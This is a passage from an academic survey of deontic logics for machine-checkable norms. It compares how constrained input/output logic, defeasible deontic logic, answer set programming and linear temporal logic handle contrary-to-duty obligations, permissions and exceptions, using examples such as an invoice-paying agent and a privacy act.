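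Parent and van der Torre (2015) apply this procedure to Chisholm's example in *Constrained I/O logics*. The norms are (⊤, *g*), (*g*, *t*) and (¬*g*, ¬*t*), and the input is ¬*g*. The first norm is unconditional, so it produces *g*. With reuse, *g* triggers the second norm, which produces *t*, and the input triggers the third, which produces ¬*t*. The output contains both *t* and ¬*t*, and therefore every formula. Without reuse, the output would be consistent, but Jones would be obliged both to go and not to say that he was going.

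Makinson and van der Torre's remedy is to keep the largest sets of norms whose output is consistent with a set of constraints. In contrary-to-duty cases, the constraints are the facts themselves, because nobody can now change them. Any set that includes (⊤, *g*) produces *g*, which conflicts with the fact ¬*g*, so that norm is discarded. The norm (*g*, *t*) can stay because nothing then triggers it. Only (¬*g*, ¬*t*) is active, and the output is ¬*t*, the duty Jones needs. If the input is *g* instead, all three norms stay and the output is *g* and *t*.

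The same procedure works for several levels of violation. Suppose the company adds a norm that the agent must suspend itself if it has paid without approval and failed to notify the officer. After an unapproved payment, the constraint removes N1 and the output is the duty to notify. If the agent has also missed its chance to notify, the constraint removes N1 and N2, leaving the duty to suspend.

If two managers give an agent contradictory orders, there are instead two largest sets of consistent norms, each containing one of the orders. The designer can accept the obligations that follow from at least one set, or only those that follow from both, in which case the agent need not follow either order. Parent and van der Torre also describe how to rank the norms and prefer the set with the more important ones.

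The output omits the duty that the agent has broken, which is reasonable for deciding what to do next but less satisfactory for assigning blame. Prakken and Sergot insist that an obligation still applies after it is violated, and that the owner of a white fence must still pay any fine for having a fence. N1 remains in the company's original list, so a separate check can compare it with the facts, but the constrained output alone does not show that there has been a violation.

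The gentle murder case reveals another weakness. The constraint removes the norm against killing, and the output is that Smith ought to kill gently. Since the output includes everything that follows from this, it also includes a duty to kill. A defender can say that the killing is already settled, but the same duty looked startling in SDL.

### Chains of reparation

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, join a duty and the duty that follows its violation into a single norm. They write *a* ⊗ *b* for "*a* is obligatory, and if *a* is violated, *b* is obligatory and makes up for it". The order matters, unlike in an ordinary "or", and a chain can have any number of links. N1 and N2, without the emergency and the deadline, become:

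¬*u* ⊗ *n*

The central rule of their system builds such chains. If one norm requires *a* under some conditions, and another requires *b* under conditions that include ¬*a*, the rule combines them into a norm that requires *a* ⊗ *b*. Chisholm's set becomes *g* ⊗ ¬*t*, together with the norm that Jones ought to tell if he goes. Governatori and Rotolo sort situations into three classes. A situation is ideal for a norm if it does not violate the norm, sub-ideal if it violates the first duty but fulfils a later one in the chain, and non-ideal if it violates every duty in the chain. If Jones stays at home and says nothing, the situation is sub-ideal, and if he stays at home but says he is coming, it is non-ideal. So given only that he stays at home, he ought to say nothing. For the invoice agent, the outcome of R2 (pay, notify) is sub-ideal and that of R3 (pay, no notice) is non-ideal, a difference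 that the formula about the order of events could not express.

Contrary-to-duty norms may not all be reparations. Governatori and Rotolo treat such norms as a special kind of exception, and they paraphrase a chain, from the standpoint of the person under the norm, as "do x or you will be sanctioned". Both options are acceptable in their system, but doing x is better. A company might not agree that a notice makes up for an unapproved payment, and might want the notice only to limit the damage. The rule that builds chains does not distinguish between reparation and limiting damage.

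Governatori and Rotolo combined the chains with defeasible logic, in which a rule's conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. The result is defeasible deontic logic. Its conclusions carry tags that record what an engine has established. The tag +∂ₒ*n* means that the engine has a defeasible proof that *n* is obligatory, and −∂ₒ*n* means that it has shown there is no such proof. To obtain +∂ₒ*n*, the engine needs a rule that has *n* in its chain and meets three conditions:

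- The engine has already proved everything in the rule's condition.
- For each earlier link in the chain, the engine has proved both that it was obligatory and that it did not happen.
- Every rule for the opposite conclusion either fails to apply or loses to a stronger rule.

Suppose the engine has the chain ¬*u* ⊗ *n*, the rule that the agent must not notify anyone if there has been no unapproved payment, and the fact *u*. The chain has no condition, and no rule supports a duty to make an unapproved payment, so the engine concludes +∂ₒ¬*u*. The fact *u* shows that the agent violated this duty, so the engine moves on to *n*. The rule against notifying does not apply, because there has been an unapproved payment, so the engine concludes +∂ₒ*n*. It has derived both the violated duty and the new one, which constrained input/output logic does not do.

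The second condition also covers R4, in which the agent pays during an emergency. If the permission in N3 defeats the prohibition, the engine cannot prove that ¬*u* was obligatory, so it does not reach *n* and the agent owes no notice.

An engine can compute all the conclusions of such a theory in time that grows linearly with the theory's size. One reason is that the rules contain only simple propositions and their negations, so the engine never has to test whether a complicated formula is satisfiable. This restriction also blocks some paradoxes. The engine can't combine O¬*u* and O*n* into a duty to report a payment that never happened, because its language has no combined duties. It also doesn't infer from a duty to murder gently that Smith ought to murder. But it doesn't infer a ban on gentle murder from a ban on murder either, so the author of the rules has to add that connection.

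Lang (2020), in *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, proved that a substantial fragment of the logic of ⊗ translates into classical modal logic, so the chains may be partly a matter of notation. A drafter would probably still find ¬*u* ⊗ *n* easier to check than its translation.

### Encodings that run on existing solvers

Many deontic logics have no fast software of their own. In *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023) name defeasible deontic logic as an exception and propose using answer set programming (ASP) for the others. An ASP program is a list of rules, and a solver returns its answer sets, which are consistent sets of statements that satisfy all the rules. A program can also include weak constraints. An answer set may break these but incurs a penalty, and the solver looks for the answer sets with the lowest penalties. Each penalty has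 a level, and the solver minimises penalties at higher levels first.

Hatschka and colleagues begin with a common core of rules, under which the solver guesses which actions are obligatory, which are forbidden and which the agent performs. Every duty in an answer set costs one unit at level 1, which discourages the solver from inventing duties. Norms then become weak constraints at higher levels. Adapted to the invoice agent, their pattern for a contrary-to-duty norm would turn N2 into this line:

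`:~ do(pay_unapproved), -o(notify). [1:2]`

The line adds a penalty of one unit at level 2 to any answer set in which the agent pays without approval and has no duty to notify. Including the duty adds a penalty of one unit at level 1, which has lower priority, so the solver includes it whenever the agent pays without approval.

In this encoding, the second duty depends on the act rather than the breach, a weakness that Governatori criticised. Hatschka and colleagues ran into this problem with Prakken and Sergot's fence example, in which a cottage by the sea may have a fence. They had to add the seaside exception to both the rule against fences and the rule about white fences, because otherwise a permitted fence would have to be white. An engineer would likewise have to repeat the emergency exception in N2.

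Their core also excludes any answer set in which the agent does something forbidden. Once the agent has paid, the prohibition on paying can no longer appear in an answer set, and the only sign of the violation is the penalty for omitting that prohibition. The encoding thus chooses the right next action but records violations poorly, much as constrained input/output logic does. Hatschka and colleagues used it to filter the actions of an agent playing Pac-Man, where the choice of next action is what matters.

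Gupta and colleagues use ASP more directly, turning O*p* into a strict constraint that rejects every answer set in which *p* is not provable. The two SDL forms of a conditional duty, O(*q* → *p*) and *q* → O*p*, become the same line of code, so the distinction that caused trouble in Chisholm's set is no longer visible in the program. The only remaining difference is whether the condition refers to the actual world or an ideal one. The programmer has to keep track of this, and can include or leave out particular norms as the situation requires.

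Other logics can be translated into problems that existing software solves. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* converts questions about norms into satisfiability problems, which ask whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true. Ciabattoni and colleagues mention a similar translation for Åqvist's systems. SAT and ASP solvers are often fast in practice, but because they search among combinations, they do not guarantee linear time as defeasible deontic logic does.

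### Why there is no agreed logic

The table compares the approaches on Chisholm's set. The Anderson row uses a single violation letter, and the ASP row uses the weak constraints of Hatschka and colleagues.

| Approach | Consistent? | Factual detachment? | Sentences independent? | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated obligations | yes, if the duties apply at suitable times | only once the condition is settled | depends on the form of conditional | depends on the temporal logic |
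| Anderson's reduction | no | yes | yes | provers for modal logic |
| Ranked worlds (F and G) | yes | no | yes | translation to SAT |
| Constrained input/output logic | yes | yes | yes | translation to SAT, with repeated consistency tests |
| Defeasible deontic logic with ⊗ | yes | yes | yes | linear time |
| ASP | yes | yes | yes | search by a solver |

Defeasible deontic logic does best on these four counts, and it is probably the best choice for an agent that has to look up its duties while it works. It has not replaced the others, partly because it has limitations that the table leaves out. Working out what a body of law implies in general requires "and", "or" and logical consequence, which the linear-time engine largely lacks. Ciabattoni and colleagues prefer ranked worlds for explaining legal conclusions because a ranking can supply a counterexample, a concrete model in which an alleged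 duty does not hold.

Researchers also disagree about what results a logic should deliver, including which kind of detachment it should keep. Constrained input/output logic drops a violated duty from its output, while Prakken and Sergot consider it essential that the duty still applies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that different puzzles may need different solutions, in which case no single system would pass every test.

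In *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, Piazza and Sabatini (2025) consider the proof methods for input/output logic to be still at an early stage. They propose proofs in which each step lists what must and must not follow from its premises, so a reader can check at each step whether a norm applies.

Most of these logics cannot express deadlines in their basic form. N2 gives the invoice agent three steps to notify the officer, but the chain ¬*u* ⊗ *n* does not represent time, and neither do the pairs or the ranked worlds. An engine using them can derive that the agent owes a notice but cannot determine when the notice is late.

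## Can temporal logic express the same norms?

Linear temporal logic can represent time, which most deontic logics cannot, and it has better tools. A model checker is a program that takes a description of a system and checks whether every possible run satisfies a given temporal formula. Hardware and software companies use model checkers widely, and Governatori suspected that this success is one reason so many researchers on normative multi-agent systems and business processes have written norms in temporal logic. If the method works, a company could use existing software to check its invoice agent against N1 to N3. Governatori doubted that it works, and researchers have argued about his example since.

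### The privacy act

The fictional privacy act from which Governatori took his rule on destroying data has three sections:

- A body must not collect personal information without a court order.
- If a body has collected personal information illegally, destroying it before accessing it is a defence.
- A body must not collect medical information unless it is permitted to collect personal information.

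The act defines personal and medical information so that they do not overlap. Suppose a body with no court order collects both at once, then destroys the personal information unread. The destruction excuses the collection of personal information. But the body never had permission to collect it, so it was not allowed to collect medical information either, and nothing excuses that second offence. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including corporate counsel, high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed without hesitation that the medical collection was illegal. He calls this only a "pseudo empirical" check, since a real one would need a court ruling. The check supports his reading of the act but does not settle whether temporal logic can express it.

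To translate the act, Governatori wrote a prohibition on collecting as G ¬collect, "the body never collects". If permission is the absence of a prohibition, permission to collect becomes ¬G ¬collect, which is equivalent to F collect, "the body eventually collects".

His first attempt failed in two places. A court order made the formulas contradictory, because they then implied both that the body would never collect data and that it would. He fixed this by making the prohibition apply only when there is no court order. The duty to destroy the data was harder to fix. It should arise when the body collects data despite the prohibition, but G ¬collect ∧ collect is never true, so a duty with that condition never arises. He therefore gave the reparation operator ⊗ a temporal meaning: *a* ⊗ *b* is true of a run if *a* holds at every step, or if *a* fails at some step and *b* holds then or later.

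The result was four formulas. Governatori numbers them N1 to N4, but T1 to T4 will keep them apart from the norms of the invoice agent:

- T1: ¬order → (¬collect ⊗ destroy)
- T2: order → F collect
- T3: G ¬collect → G ¬medical
- T4: F collect → F medical

The disputed run contains no court order. The body collects both personal and medical information at step 1 and destroys the personal information at step 2. T1 is true because the destruction follows the collection, T2 because there is no order, and T4 because the run contains both kinds of collection. T3 was supposed to mean that if collecting personal information is forbidden, so is collecting medical information. But G ¬collect is true only if the body never collects personal information. Once the body breaks that ban, the condition of T3 is false, so T3 is true and the ban on collecting medical information no longer applies. The illegal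 collection has the same effect on T3 as a court order should have had. All four formulas are therefore true at every step of the run, although the lawyers unanimously called it illegal.

Some lawful conduct also violates the formulas. T2 is false if a body obtains a court order but does not use it. T3 and T4 together imply that a body collects personal information at some point if and only if it collects medical information at some point, so a body that has an order but collects only personal information violates T4. Governatori mentions this equivalence in a footnote and considers it harmless for his purpose.

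*No Time for Compliance* (Governatori and Hashmi, 2015) makes a similar argument against software that uses temporal logic to check business processes. Governatori says that his example refutes one formalisation, not LTL as such, and that the paradox is easy to reproduce in standard deontic logic. He attributes the paradox to treating a compensated violation as legal. If "permitted" means "true in at least one legal state", the violation itself is then permitted.

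### Sorting runs instead of translating norms

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the problem lay entirely in T1 to T4. They wrote one formula for each class of run that the act distinguishes, without trying to translate "obligatory" or "permitted".

Fully compliant runs:

G(order ∨ (¬order ∧ ¬collect ∧ ¬medical))

Weakly compliant runs:

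F(¬order ∧ collect) ∧ G((¬order ∧ collect) → F destroy) ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)

Violating runs:

F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (collect ∧ ¬F destroy)))

In a fully compliant run, the body never collects anything without an order. In a weakly compliant run, it collects personal information without an order at least once, destroys it every time, and never collects medical information without an order. In a violating run, it collects medical information without an order, or collects personal information without an order and never destroys it.

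Alechina and colleagues say that these three formulas sort all possible runs into classes that don't overlap, and checking the cases confirms it. If a run contains a medical collection without an order, only the third formula is true. Otherwise, the result depends on the personal collections without an order. If there are none, only the first formula is true. If there are some and destruction follows each of them, only the second is true. If destruction fails to follow at least one, only the third is true. Governatori's run belongs to the third class, as his lawyers said it should.

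Alechina and colleagues are surely right about permission. A court order allows a body to collect information, but the body may never do so. Governatori agrees that F is a poor choice, but he argues that it follows from the usual definition of permission once G is used for prohibition, and that LTL would have no way to express permission without it. The three formulas avoid the problem because they contain no permissions. Under them, collecting information is not a violation when there is a court order.

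The formulas are still simpler than a real statute. F destroy has no time limit, and Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would set one. They also say that "the body does not read the data until it has destroyed them", ¬read U destroyed, would be closer to the wording of the act. Their longer treatment in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018) covers deadlines. It adds operators for "previously" and "since", which make LTL more convenient but not more expressive. There, a step violates an obligation if the deadline has arrived, the required event is not happening, and neither the event nor the deadline has occurred since the obligation was triggered. A log is enough to check this because the condition depends only on the run's history up to that step.

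The same method works for the invoice agent. Let *v* stand for pay ∧ ¬approved ∧ ¬emergency, a payment that violates N1, where "approved" stays true once someone has given approval. Let *n*₃ stand for X notify ∨ XX notify ∨ XXX notify, a notice within three steps. Then:

- G ¬*v* is true of the fully compliant runs, R1 (approve, pay) and R4 (emergency, pay).
- F *v* ∧ G(*v* → *n*₃) is true of R2 (pay, notify).
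- F(*v* ∧ ¬*n*₃) is true of R3 (pay, no notice).

So longer formulas about the order of events can distinguish R2 from R3, and they include the deadline missing from the chain ¬*u* ⊗ *n*.

Governatori had anticipated a reply of this kind. He wrote that one could collect all the runs that do not breach the norms and derive a specification from them, but he considered this useless, partly because the check would always succeed if the specification came from the system being tested. This objection does not apply to Alechina and colleagues, who took their formulas from the act. Governatori's own run violates those formulas, so the check can fail.

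His other reason is harder to answer. Before anyone can write the formulas, someone has to work out which norms are in force and when. The third section of the act refers to permission to collect personal information, whatever the source of that permission, and does not mention court orders. Alechina and colleagues could write ¬order → ¬medical only because they had already inferred from the first section that a body has this permission exactly when it has an order. If a legislature amended the first section so that the consent of the person concerned was also sufficient, it could leave the third section unchanged, but all three formulas would have to change, including the parts about medical information. This takes a minute with four propositions, but it may be most of the work of formalising a statute full of cross-references.

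### Why no formula behaves as an obligation

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to express a norm. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separate two things it could mean. An explicit representation would be an LTL operator that behaves as an obligation does in deontic logic. An implicit representation is a formula that is true of exactly the runs that comply with a norm, or with a whole set of norms, and they call such a formula a compliance specification. Governatori conjectured that the explicit kind was impossible, while Alechina and colleagues were producing the implicit kind. Neufeld and colleagues proved Governatori's conjecture as follows:

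1. Suppose that some LTL formula φ directly represents O(*q* | *p*), "*q* is obligatory given *p*", and that a run satisfies the formula for a norm exactly when it complies with the norm.
2. Choose an obligation that at least one run complies with. That run satisfies φ.
3. Since φ represents "*q* is obligatory given *p*", its negation ¬φ should represent "*q* is not obligatory given *p*".
4. This is a permission to do otherwise. No run can violate a permission, so the chosen run complies with it as well.
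5. The run therefore satisfies ¬φ as well as φ, which is impossible.

In R1, the agent waits for approval, so the run complies with a ban on unapproved payments. It would also comply with a norm that allowed unapproved payments, as would every other run. A run can therefore comply with both a norm and its negation, but a formula and its negation cannot both be true of the same run.

Neufeld and colleagues state only one assumption separately, that it is possible to comply with at least one obligation, and hardly anyone would dispute it. Step 5 of the proof also relies on a stronger assumption, that truth is linked to compliance for permissions as well as obligations. Their conjecture makes this link only for obligations. Someone who rejects the link for permissions can keep the formula G(*p* → *q*), "whenever *p*, also *q*", which is true of exactly the runs that comply with O(*q* | *p*),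 without reading its negation as a permission. Neufeld and colleagues do roughly this, keeping the link for obligations but giving up the claim that the formula is itself an obligation.

The proof does not depend on time and would apply to any logic in which a formula and its negation are never both true of the same run, provided that truth is supposed to coincide with compliance. It does not apply to standard deontic logic, which does not equate truth with compliance: O¬*u* can be true in a world where the agent violates it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer another temporal logic to LTL, and it does not affect the formulas of Alechina and colleagues, which were never meant to be obligations. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) still hold that no LTL formula faithfully models an obligation, and they use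 formulas for the conditions of violation instead.

### Computing the formula

Neufeld and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that generates a compliance specification from norms written in defeasible deontic logic and a list of labels that describe the states an agent can be in. For every combination of labels, the algorithm gives the labels to a theorem prover as facts, and the prover derives the obligations that follow. If the prover derives an obligation but cannot derive that the agent has fulfilled it, the combination is a bad state. The specification requires that the agent never enter a bad state.

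With the labels "pay", "approved" and "emergency", the invoice agent has eight combinations to check, and under N1 and N3 only one of them is bad. If the agent pays with approval, the prohibition does not apply, and if it pays in an emergency, N3 defeats the prohibition. That leaves payment with neither, and the specification is

G ¬(pay ∧ ¬approved ∧ ¬emergency),

which is G ¬*v*. The negated labels are essential. The general formula that Neufeld and colleagues print mentions only the labels that are true in a bad state, which here would give G ¬pay and rule out approved payments too.

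The algorithm partly addresses Governatori's complaint about human labour, because it automatically works out which norms are in force in each state. It can also apply constitutive norms, rules by which one thing counts as another. But the theorem prover for the deontic logic does the reasoning, and LTL only expresses the outcome.

It also takes a lot of computation. Each call to the linear-time prover is fast, but each new label doubles the number of combinations. The game in Neufeld and colleagues' experiment has 29 labels, which gives about 537 million combinations, although many of them can never occur. They point out that the algorithm has to run only once, before the agent's training begins, which is true as long as the norms stay the same. The exponential running time may be avoidable in some cases, since Solda, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) combined temporal and deontic reasoning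 in answer set programming and found a polynomial-time translation into LTL for one fragment of their logic.

Actions cause a different problem, because labels describe states but many norms are about what an agent does. For example, a driver at a red light ought to stop, but the first version of the algorithm would classify just being at a red light as a violation because "stop" is not among the facts. And it would not flag driving, although drinking while driving is forbidden. A second version therefore describes each action by the states before and after it, and requires or forbids that change of state.

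However, different actions can produce the same change. In the game, cutting down a tree turns it into wood, so the agent goes from a cell with a tree to a cell with wood. An agent that walks from a tree to a neighbouring cell that already has wood makes the same change, so a formula that forbids cutting down the tree also forbids the walk.

### Full compliance and weak compliance

The most serious limitation concerns contrary-to-duty norms. Neufeld and colleagues call a run fully compliant if it violates no obligation, and weakly compliant if it complies with a contrary-to-duty obligation for each obligation it violates. Every fully compliant run is therefore also weakly compliant, whereas Alechina and colleagues put the two kinds of run in separate classes. A designer who wants a single compliance specification has to choose between full and weak compliance, and Neufeld and colleagues prove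 a proposition about each choice.

With full compliance, the contrary-to-duty norm N2 is redundant. The formula for N1 is G ¬*v*, and the formula for N2 is G(*v* → *n*₃). If the agent never makes a forbidden payment, the condition of N2 never arises, so N2 cannot be violated. The conjunction G ¬*v* ∧ G(*v* → *n*₃) is therefore equivalent to G ¬*v* alone. Like ¬pay W approve, it is false of both R2 and R3 and cannot guide an agent that has already paid.

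With weak compliance, the primary norm is redundant, leaving only G(*v* → *n*₃). This formula is correctly true of R2 and false of R3, but it is also true of R1, so it does not distinguish R1 from R2. An agent instructed only to satisfy this formula may make any payment without approval, as long as a notice follows within three steps.

| Run | Steps | Full compliance: G ¬*v* | Weak compliance: G(*v* → *n*₃) |
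|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | approve, pay | true | true |
| R2 | pay, notify | false | true |
| R3 | pay, no notice | false | false |
| R4 | emergency, pay | true | true |

The second proposition does not cover norms that depend on the primary obligation being in force. N2 as originally worded, "if it has violated N1", is such a norm, because deleting N1 would leave nothing to violate and N2 would never apply. The proposition applies only once "has violated N1" is replaced with a description of the act and its circumstances, such as *v*. It also excludes longer chains, such as a further duty for an agent that has failed to notify. Both propositions assume that no other obligation conflicts with the two in question.

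Weak compliance is a bigger problem for some norms than for others. Neufeld and colleagues accept it for the privacy act, where destroying the data makes amends for collecting them. They reject it for gentle murder, because a rule that a killer should kill gently does not permit gentle killing. N2 is probably closer to the second case, because a company that asks to be told about unapproved payments has not agreed to them.

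### The merchant in the forest

Neufeld and colleagues tried both kinds of specification in a small computer game. The agent is a merchant who crosses a forest to reach a market, earning rewards for collecting wood and ore and for delivering them. Bandits attack in dangerous areas. The merchant can end an attack by fighting or by handing over everything it is carrying, but it cannot escape. Two norms make the merchant a "pacifist". It must stay out of dangerous areas, and if it is in one, it must negotiate with the bandits. Unloading its goods counts as negotiating. The merchant has to pass through one dangerous area to leave home, but it can avoid a second by taking a less profitable route. A sensible pacifist would go through the first area, give up its goods there, and walk around the second.

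Neither formula produced this behaviour. For full compliance, the algorithm returned four conditions that amount to G ¬at_danger, so the merchant could never leave home. For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues removed the first norm and obtained

G(at_danger → (¬empty ∧ X empty)).

The formula requires that whenever the merchant is in danger, it is carrying something, and that it is carrying nothing at the next step. This does not keep the merchant out of danger, and the most profitable route that satisfied the formula went through both dangerous areas. Taken literally, the formula also forbids the merchant to enter a dangerous area with nothing to hand over, which is another side effect of describing an action by the states before and after it.

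For comparison, Neufeld and colleagues ran the game with a normative supervisor, which consults a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic as the agent moves and filters its actions. This merchant behaved as intended. The comparison is not exact, because the supervisor controlled an agent, while the tool that would have enforced the formulas was still under development. Instead, they chose by hand the best routes that satisfied the formulas. This matters little for the result, since the two propositions already predict both failures. The experiment does not test how well an agent would learn from such formulas.

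The method did well for norms that the merchant can obey without trouble. Under an environmental rule that let the merchant pick up wood only when it had none, the specification led to the same behaviour as the supervisor.

### One formula for each norm

Both failures come from putting all the norms into a single formula. A formula is either true or false of a run, so it can sort runs into only two groups, and the invoice agent needs three: R1 with R4, then R2, then R3. A more expressive language does not remove this limit. *Linear dynamic logic on finite traces* extends LTL for runs that end, and *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) uses it to write compensation constraints, in which permanently violating one formula triggers a requirement to satisfy another. The condition can then be the violation itself, which is closer to the wording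 of N2. But a compensation constraint is true of runs with no violation and also of runs where a violation is compensated, so it cannot rank R1 above R2.

Two formulas are enough if they are kept separate. F *v* is true of the runs that violate N1, and F(*v* ∧ ¬*n*₃) is true of the runs that violate N2. Neither is true of R1 or R4, only the first is true of R2, and both are true of R3. If each violation carries a penalty, R1 ranks above R2 and R2 above R3, whatever the size of the penalties. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, used this arrangement to train a merchant, with a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to unload during an attack. The merchant unloaded in the dangerous area it had to cross and avoided the other one.

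However, the ranking comes from the penalties, which are not in the formulas, and it often depends on their values. Suppose one run contains two unapproved payments, both reported on time, and another contains one unapproved payment that the agent never reports. With penalties of 1 for violating N1 and 5 for violating N2, the total penalty is 2 for the first run and 6 for the second. With the penalties reversed, the totals are 10 and 6, so hiding one payment ranks above reporting two. Neufeld and colleagues found their weights for the merchant by trial and error.

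Engineers who work with conflicting safety rules also keep the ranking separate. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), a prioritised safety specification consists of a set of temporal formulas, a hierarchy, and a weight for each formula. The "rulebooks" in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) pair a set of rules with an ordering by importance, which may not rank every rule against every other. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) compute the penalties from a strict order of priority among the norms. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler observe that under a strict order, when every course of action carries some risk of violating the most important norm, an agent may ignore its task and all its other norms to reduce that risk slightly.

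The separate formulas also take *v* as given. Whether a particular payment counts as *v* depends on what N1 forbids, what N3 allows, and which prevails when both apply. A drafter or a deontic theorem prover has to determine this before anyone can check the formulas.

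## What do permissions, exceptions and rights add?

The invoice agent makes a forbidden payment when *v*, defined as pay ∧ ¬approved ∧ ¬emergency, is true. The formula includes ¬emergency because N3 permits payment without approval during an emergency. N3 requires nothing of the agent and matters only because it changes what N1 forbids. Exceptions, definitions and some rights work in the same indirect way. A formula about runs can usually capture their effects, but not the norms behind them.

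### Weak and strong permission

A weak permission is the absence of a prohibition. The agent has a weak permission to pay approved invoices because N1 does not apply to them and no other norm forbids paying them. A strong permission is an explicit norm that allows an act and overrides a prohibition on it, such as the agent's permission to pay without approval in an emergency.

N3 is a permission, so no run can violate it. A formula true of exactly the runs that comply with N3 is therefore true of every run, and adding it to a specification does not change which runs the specification allows.

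You cannot tell from a log which kind of permission the agent had. Suppose the company deletes N3 and rewrites N1 as "the agent must not pay without approval outside an emergency". The same runs violate the new rule, and its formula is still G ¬*v*. The difference matters if the auditors ban all unapproved payments in the last week of the financial year, and an emergency occurs that week. Under the rewritten N1, the agent had only a weak permission, which the ban removes. Under the original norms, the ban conflicts with N3 and someone has to decide which prevails, but G ¬*v* does not represent this conflict.

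Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi retell a story about a tribe of hunters in the conference proceedings *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues, 2023). A new chief permits hunting on certain days but does not forbid it on the others, and the tribe is dissatisfied because nothing has changed. The philosopher Carlos Alchourrón, who also told the story, thought that permissions matter when norms have more than one source, for example when a company and its auditors both make rules.

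Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi mainly study Mīmāṃsā, a school of Sanskrit philosophy that analysed the commands in the Vedas. Mīmāṃsā philosophers treated every permission as an exception to a more general prohibition or duty to refrain. They also thought that a command must add something new, so an act could not be both obligatory and permitted in the same circumstances. This contradicts axiom D, under which whatever is obligatory is permissible. They also considered a permitted act the less desirable option. For example, a speaker who has promised to attend a conference may withdraw if her daughter needs surgery, but she still owes the organisers an apology. N3 may be a permission of this kind, since a company could reasonably want an explanation of every emergency payment. N2 would not require one, because it applies only after a violation.

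### Free choice

"The agent may pay by card or by bank transfer" normally means that the agent can choose either. In standard deontic logic, P(*p* ∨ *q*) means only that the agent has no duty to avoid both, so the permission is consistent with a ban on transfers. An agent that relied on the permission to pay by transfer could violate that ban.

Adding the missing inference, from P(*p* ∨ *q*) to P*q*, would make any obligation imply permission for any act. O*p* implies O(*p* ∨ *q*), which implies P(*p* ∨ *q*) by axiom D, which would imply P*q*. So a duty to pay taxes would imply a permission to commit murder. The Mīmāṃsā logic avoids this result because its obligations do not imply permissions. But if it includes a version of free choice limited to possible acts, a permission to do one thing still implies a permission to do it together with any compatible act. A permission to pay would include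 a permission to pay and delete the ledger. Ciabattoni, Dik and Freschi call this consequence debatable. An engineer can avoid the problem by writing separate permissions for cards and transfers, much as the Mīmāṃsā authors allowed no "or" inside a command.

### Permissions that depend on other norms

Some norms apply only if something is permissible, like the section on medical information in the fictional privacy act. The company might add a norm of this kind:

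- N4: while the agent may pay without approval, it must keep a log of its reasons.

The formula G(emergency → log) has the same effect as N4 for now. But if the company later permits unapproved payments under €50, N4 will cover them automatically, whereas somebody will have to rewrite the formula.

Conflicts make such norms harder to apply. In 2019, the Italian government banned the Sea Watch 3, a rescue ship, from rescuing migrants in Italy's contiguous zone. Maritime law requires a ship to help a vessel in distress nearby. According to *Weak Permission is not Well-Founded, Grounded and Stable* (Governatori, 2024), maritime law also requires a ship to alert the authorities and keep clear if it is permitted not to help. Suppose nobody has settled whether the duty or the ban prevails, and the ship alerts the authorities but stays to help. If the unresolved conflict removes the duty to help,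 the ship has a weak permission not to help, so it should have kept clear. If the conflict creates no permission, the ship has not broken this rule. In the real case, an Italian tribunal decided that maritime law prevailed, but lawyers disagreed about what the ship should have done.

Governatori proves that several standard methods of reasoning with exceptions cannot derive the weak permission. One method encodes the conflict as two rules: helping is obligatory unless refraining is, and refraining is obligatory unless helping is. These rules have two solutions. In one, the ship must help and has no permission to refrain, and in the other, it must refrain and has no permission to help. A cautious engine accepts only what is true in both, so it derives neither duty and neither permission, even if the lawmakers wanted ships to keep clear in such cases.

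### Exceptions and priorities

During an emergency, N1 and N3 contradict each other if both apply without qualification. A superiority relation resolves the contradiction by ranking one norm above the other:

N1: ¬approved ⇒ O¬pay

N3: emergency ⇒ P pay

N3 > N1

Only N1 applies outside an emergency, and N3 defeats it during one. *Permissive and Regulative Norms in Deontic Logic*, by Olszewski, Parent and van der Torre, handles exceptions without ranking the norms. It defines an obligation with exceptions as one that follows from the norms imposing duties and that no strong permission contradicts. A strong permission therefore always overrides a conflicting duty. This gives the right result for N3 against N1, but N3 would also defeat an auditors' ban that was meant to override N3.

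Lawyers have long used three principles to rank norms: a higher authority prevails over a lower one, a later norm over an earlier one, and a specific norm over a general one. N3 prevails over N1 because it is more specific. The principles can conflict, for instance when a junior manager's order contradicts an earlier order from a director. Mena González, in the same proceedings, gives the traditional answer that a later order prevails over an earlier one only if both come from authorities of equal rank. Logics that rank worlds are less developed in this respect. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) leaves both priorities among obligations and the use of permissions as exceptions to future work.

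Piazza and Sabatini put the exception inside the norm, as an "unless" condition. In one of their examples, a man who prays ought to wear tefillin (small leather boxes containing scripture) unless it is night. The rule applies unless the available information implies that it is night. If N1 had this form, an agent that could not tell whether there was an emergency would have to wait for approval. Such an agent cannot work out what to do from the ¬emergency in *v*, because whether it is true does not depend on what the agent knows.

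LTL has no superiority relation, so an exception has to be written into the condition of the norm it overrides. Governatori rewrites every formula as a conditional, then adds the negation of the exception's condition to the formula that the exception overrides. This is why *v* contains ¬emergency. If the company then permits unapproved payments under €50, an engineer has to change the formulas for full compliance, weak compliance, each violation and N4, much as one amendment to the privacy act would change all of its formulas. Defining *v* once and using it everywhere reduces the work, but some norms then refer to others through *v*, and LTL itself does not provide such references.

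### References between rules in a real regulation

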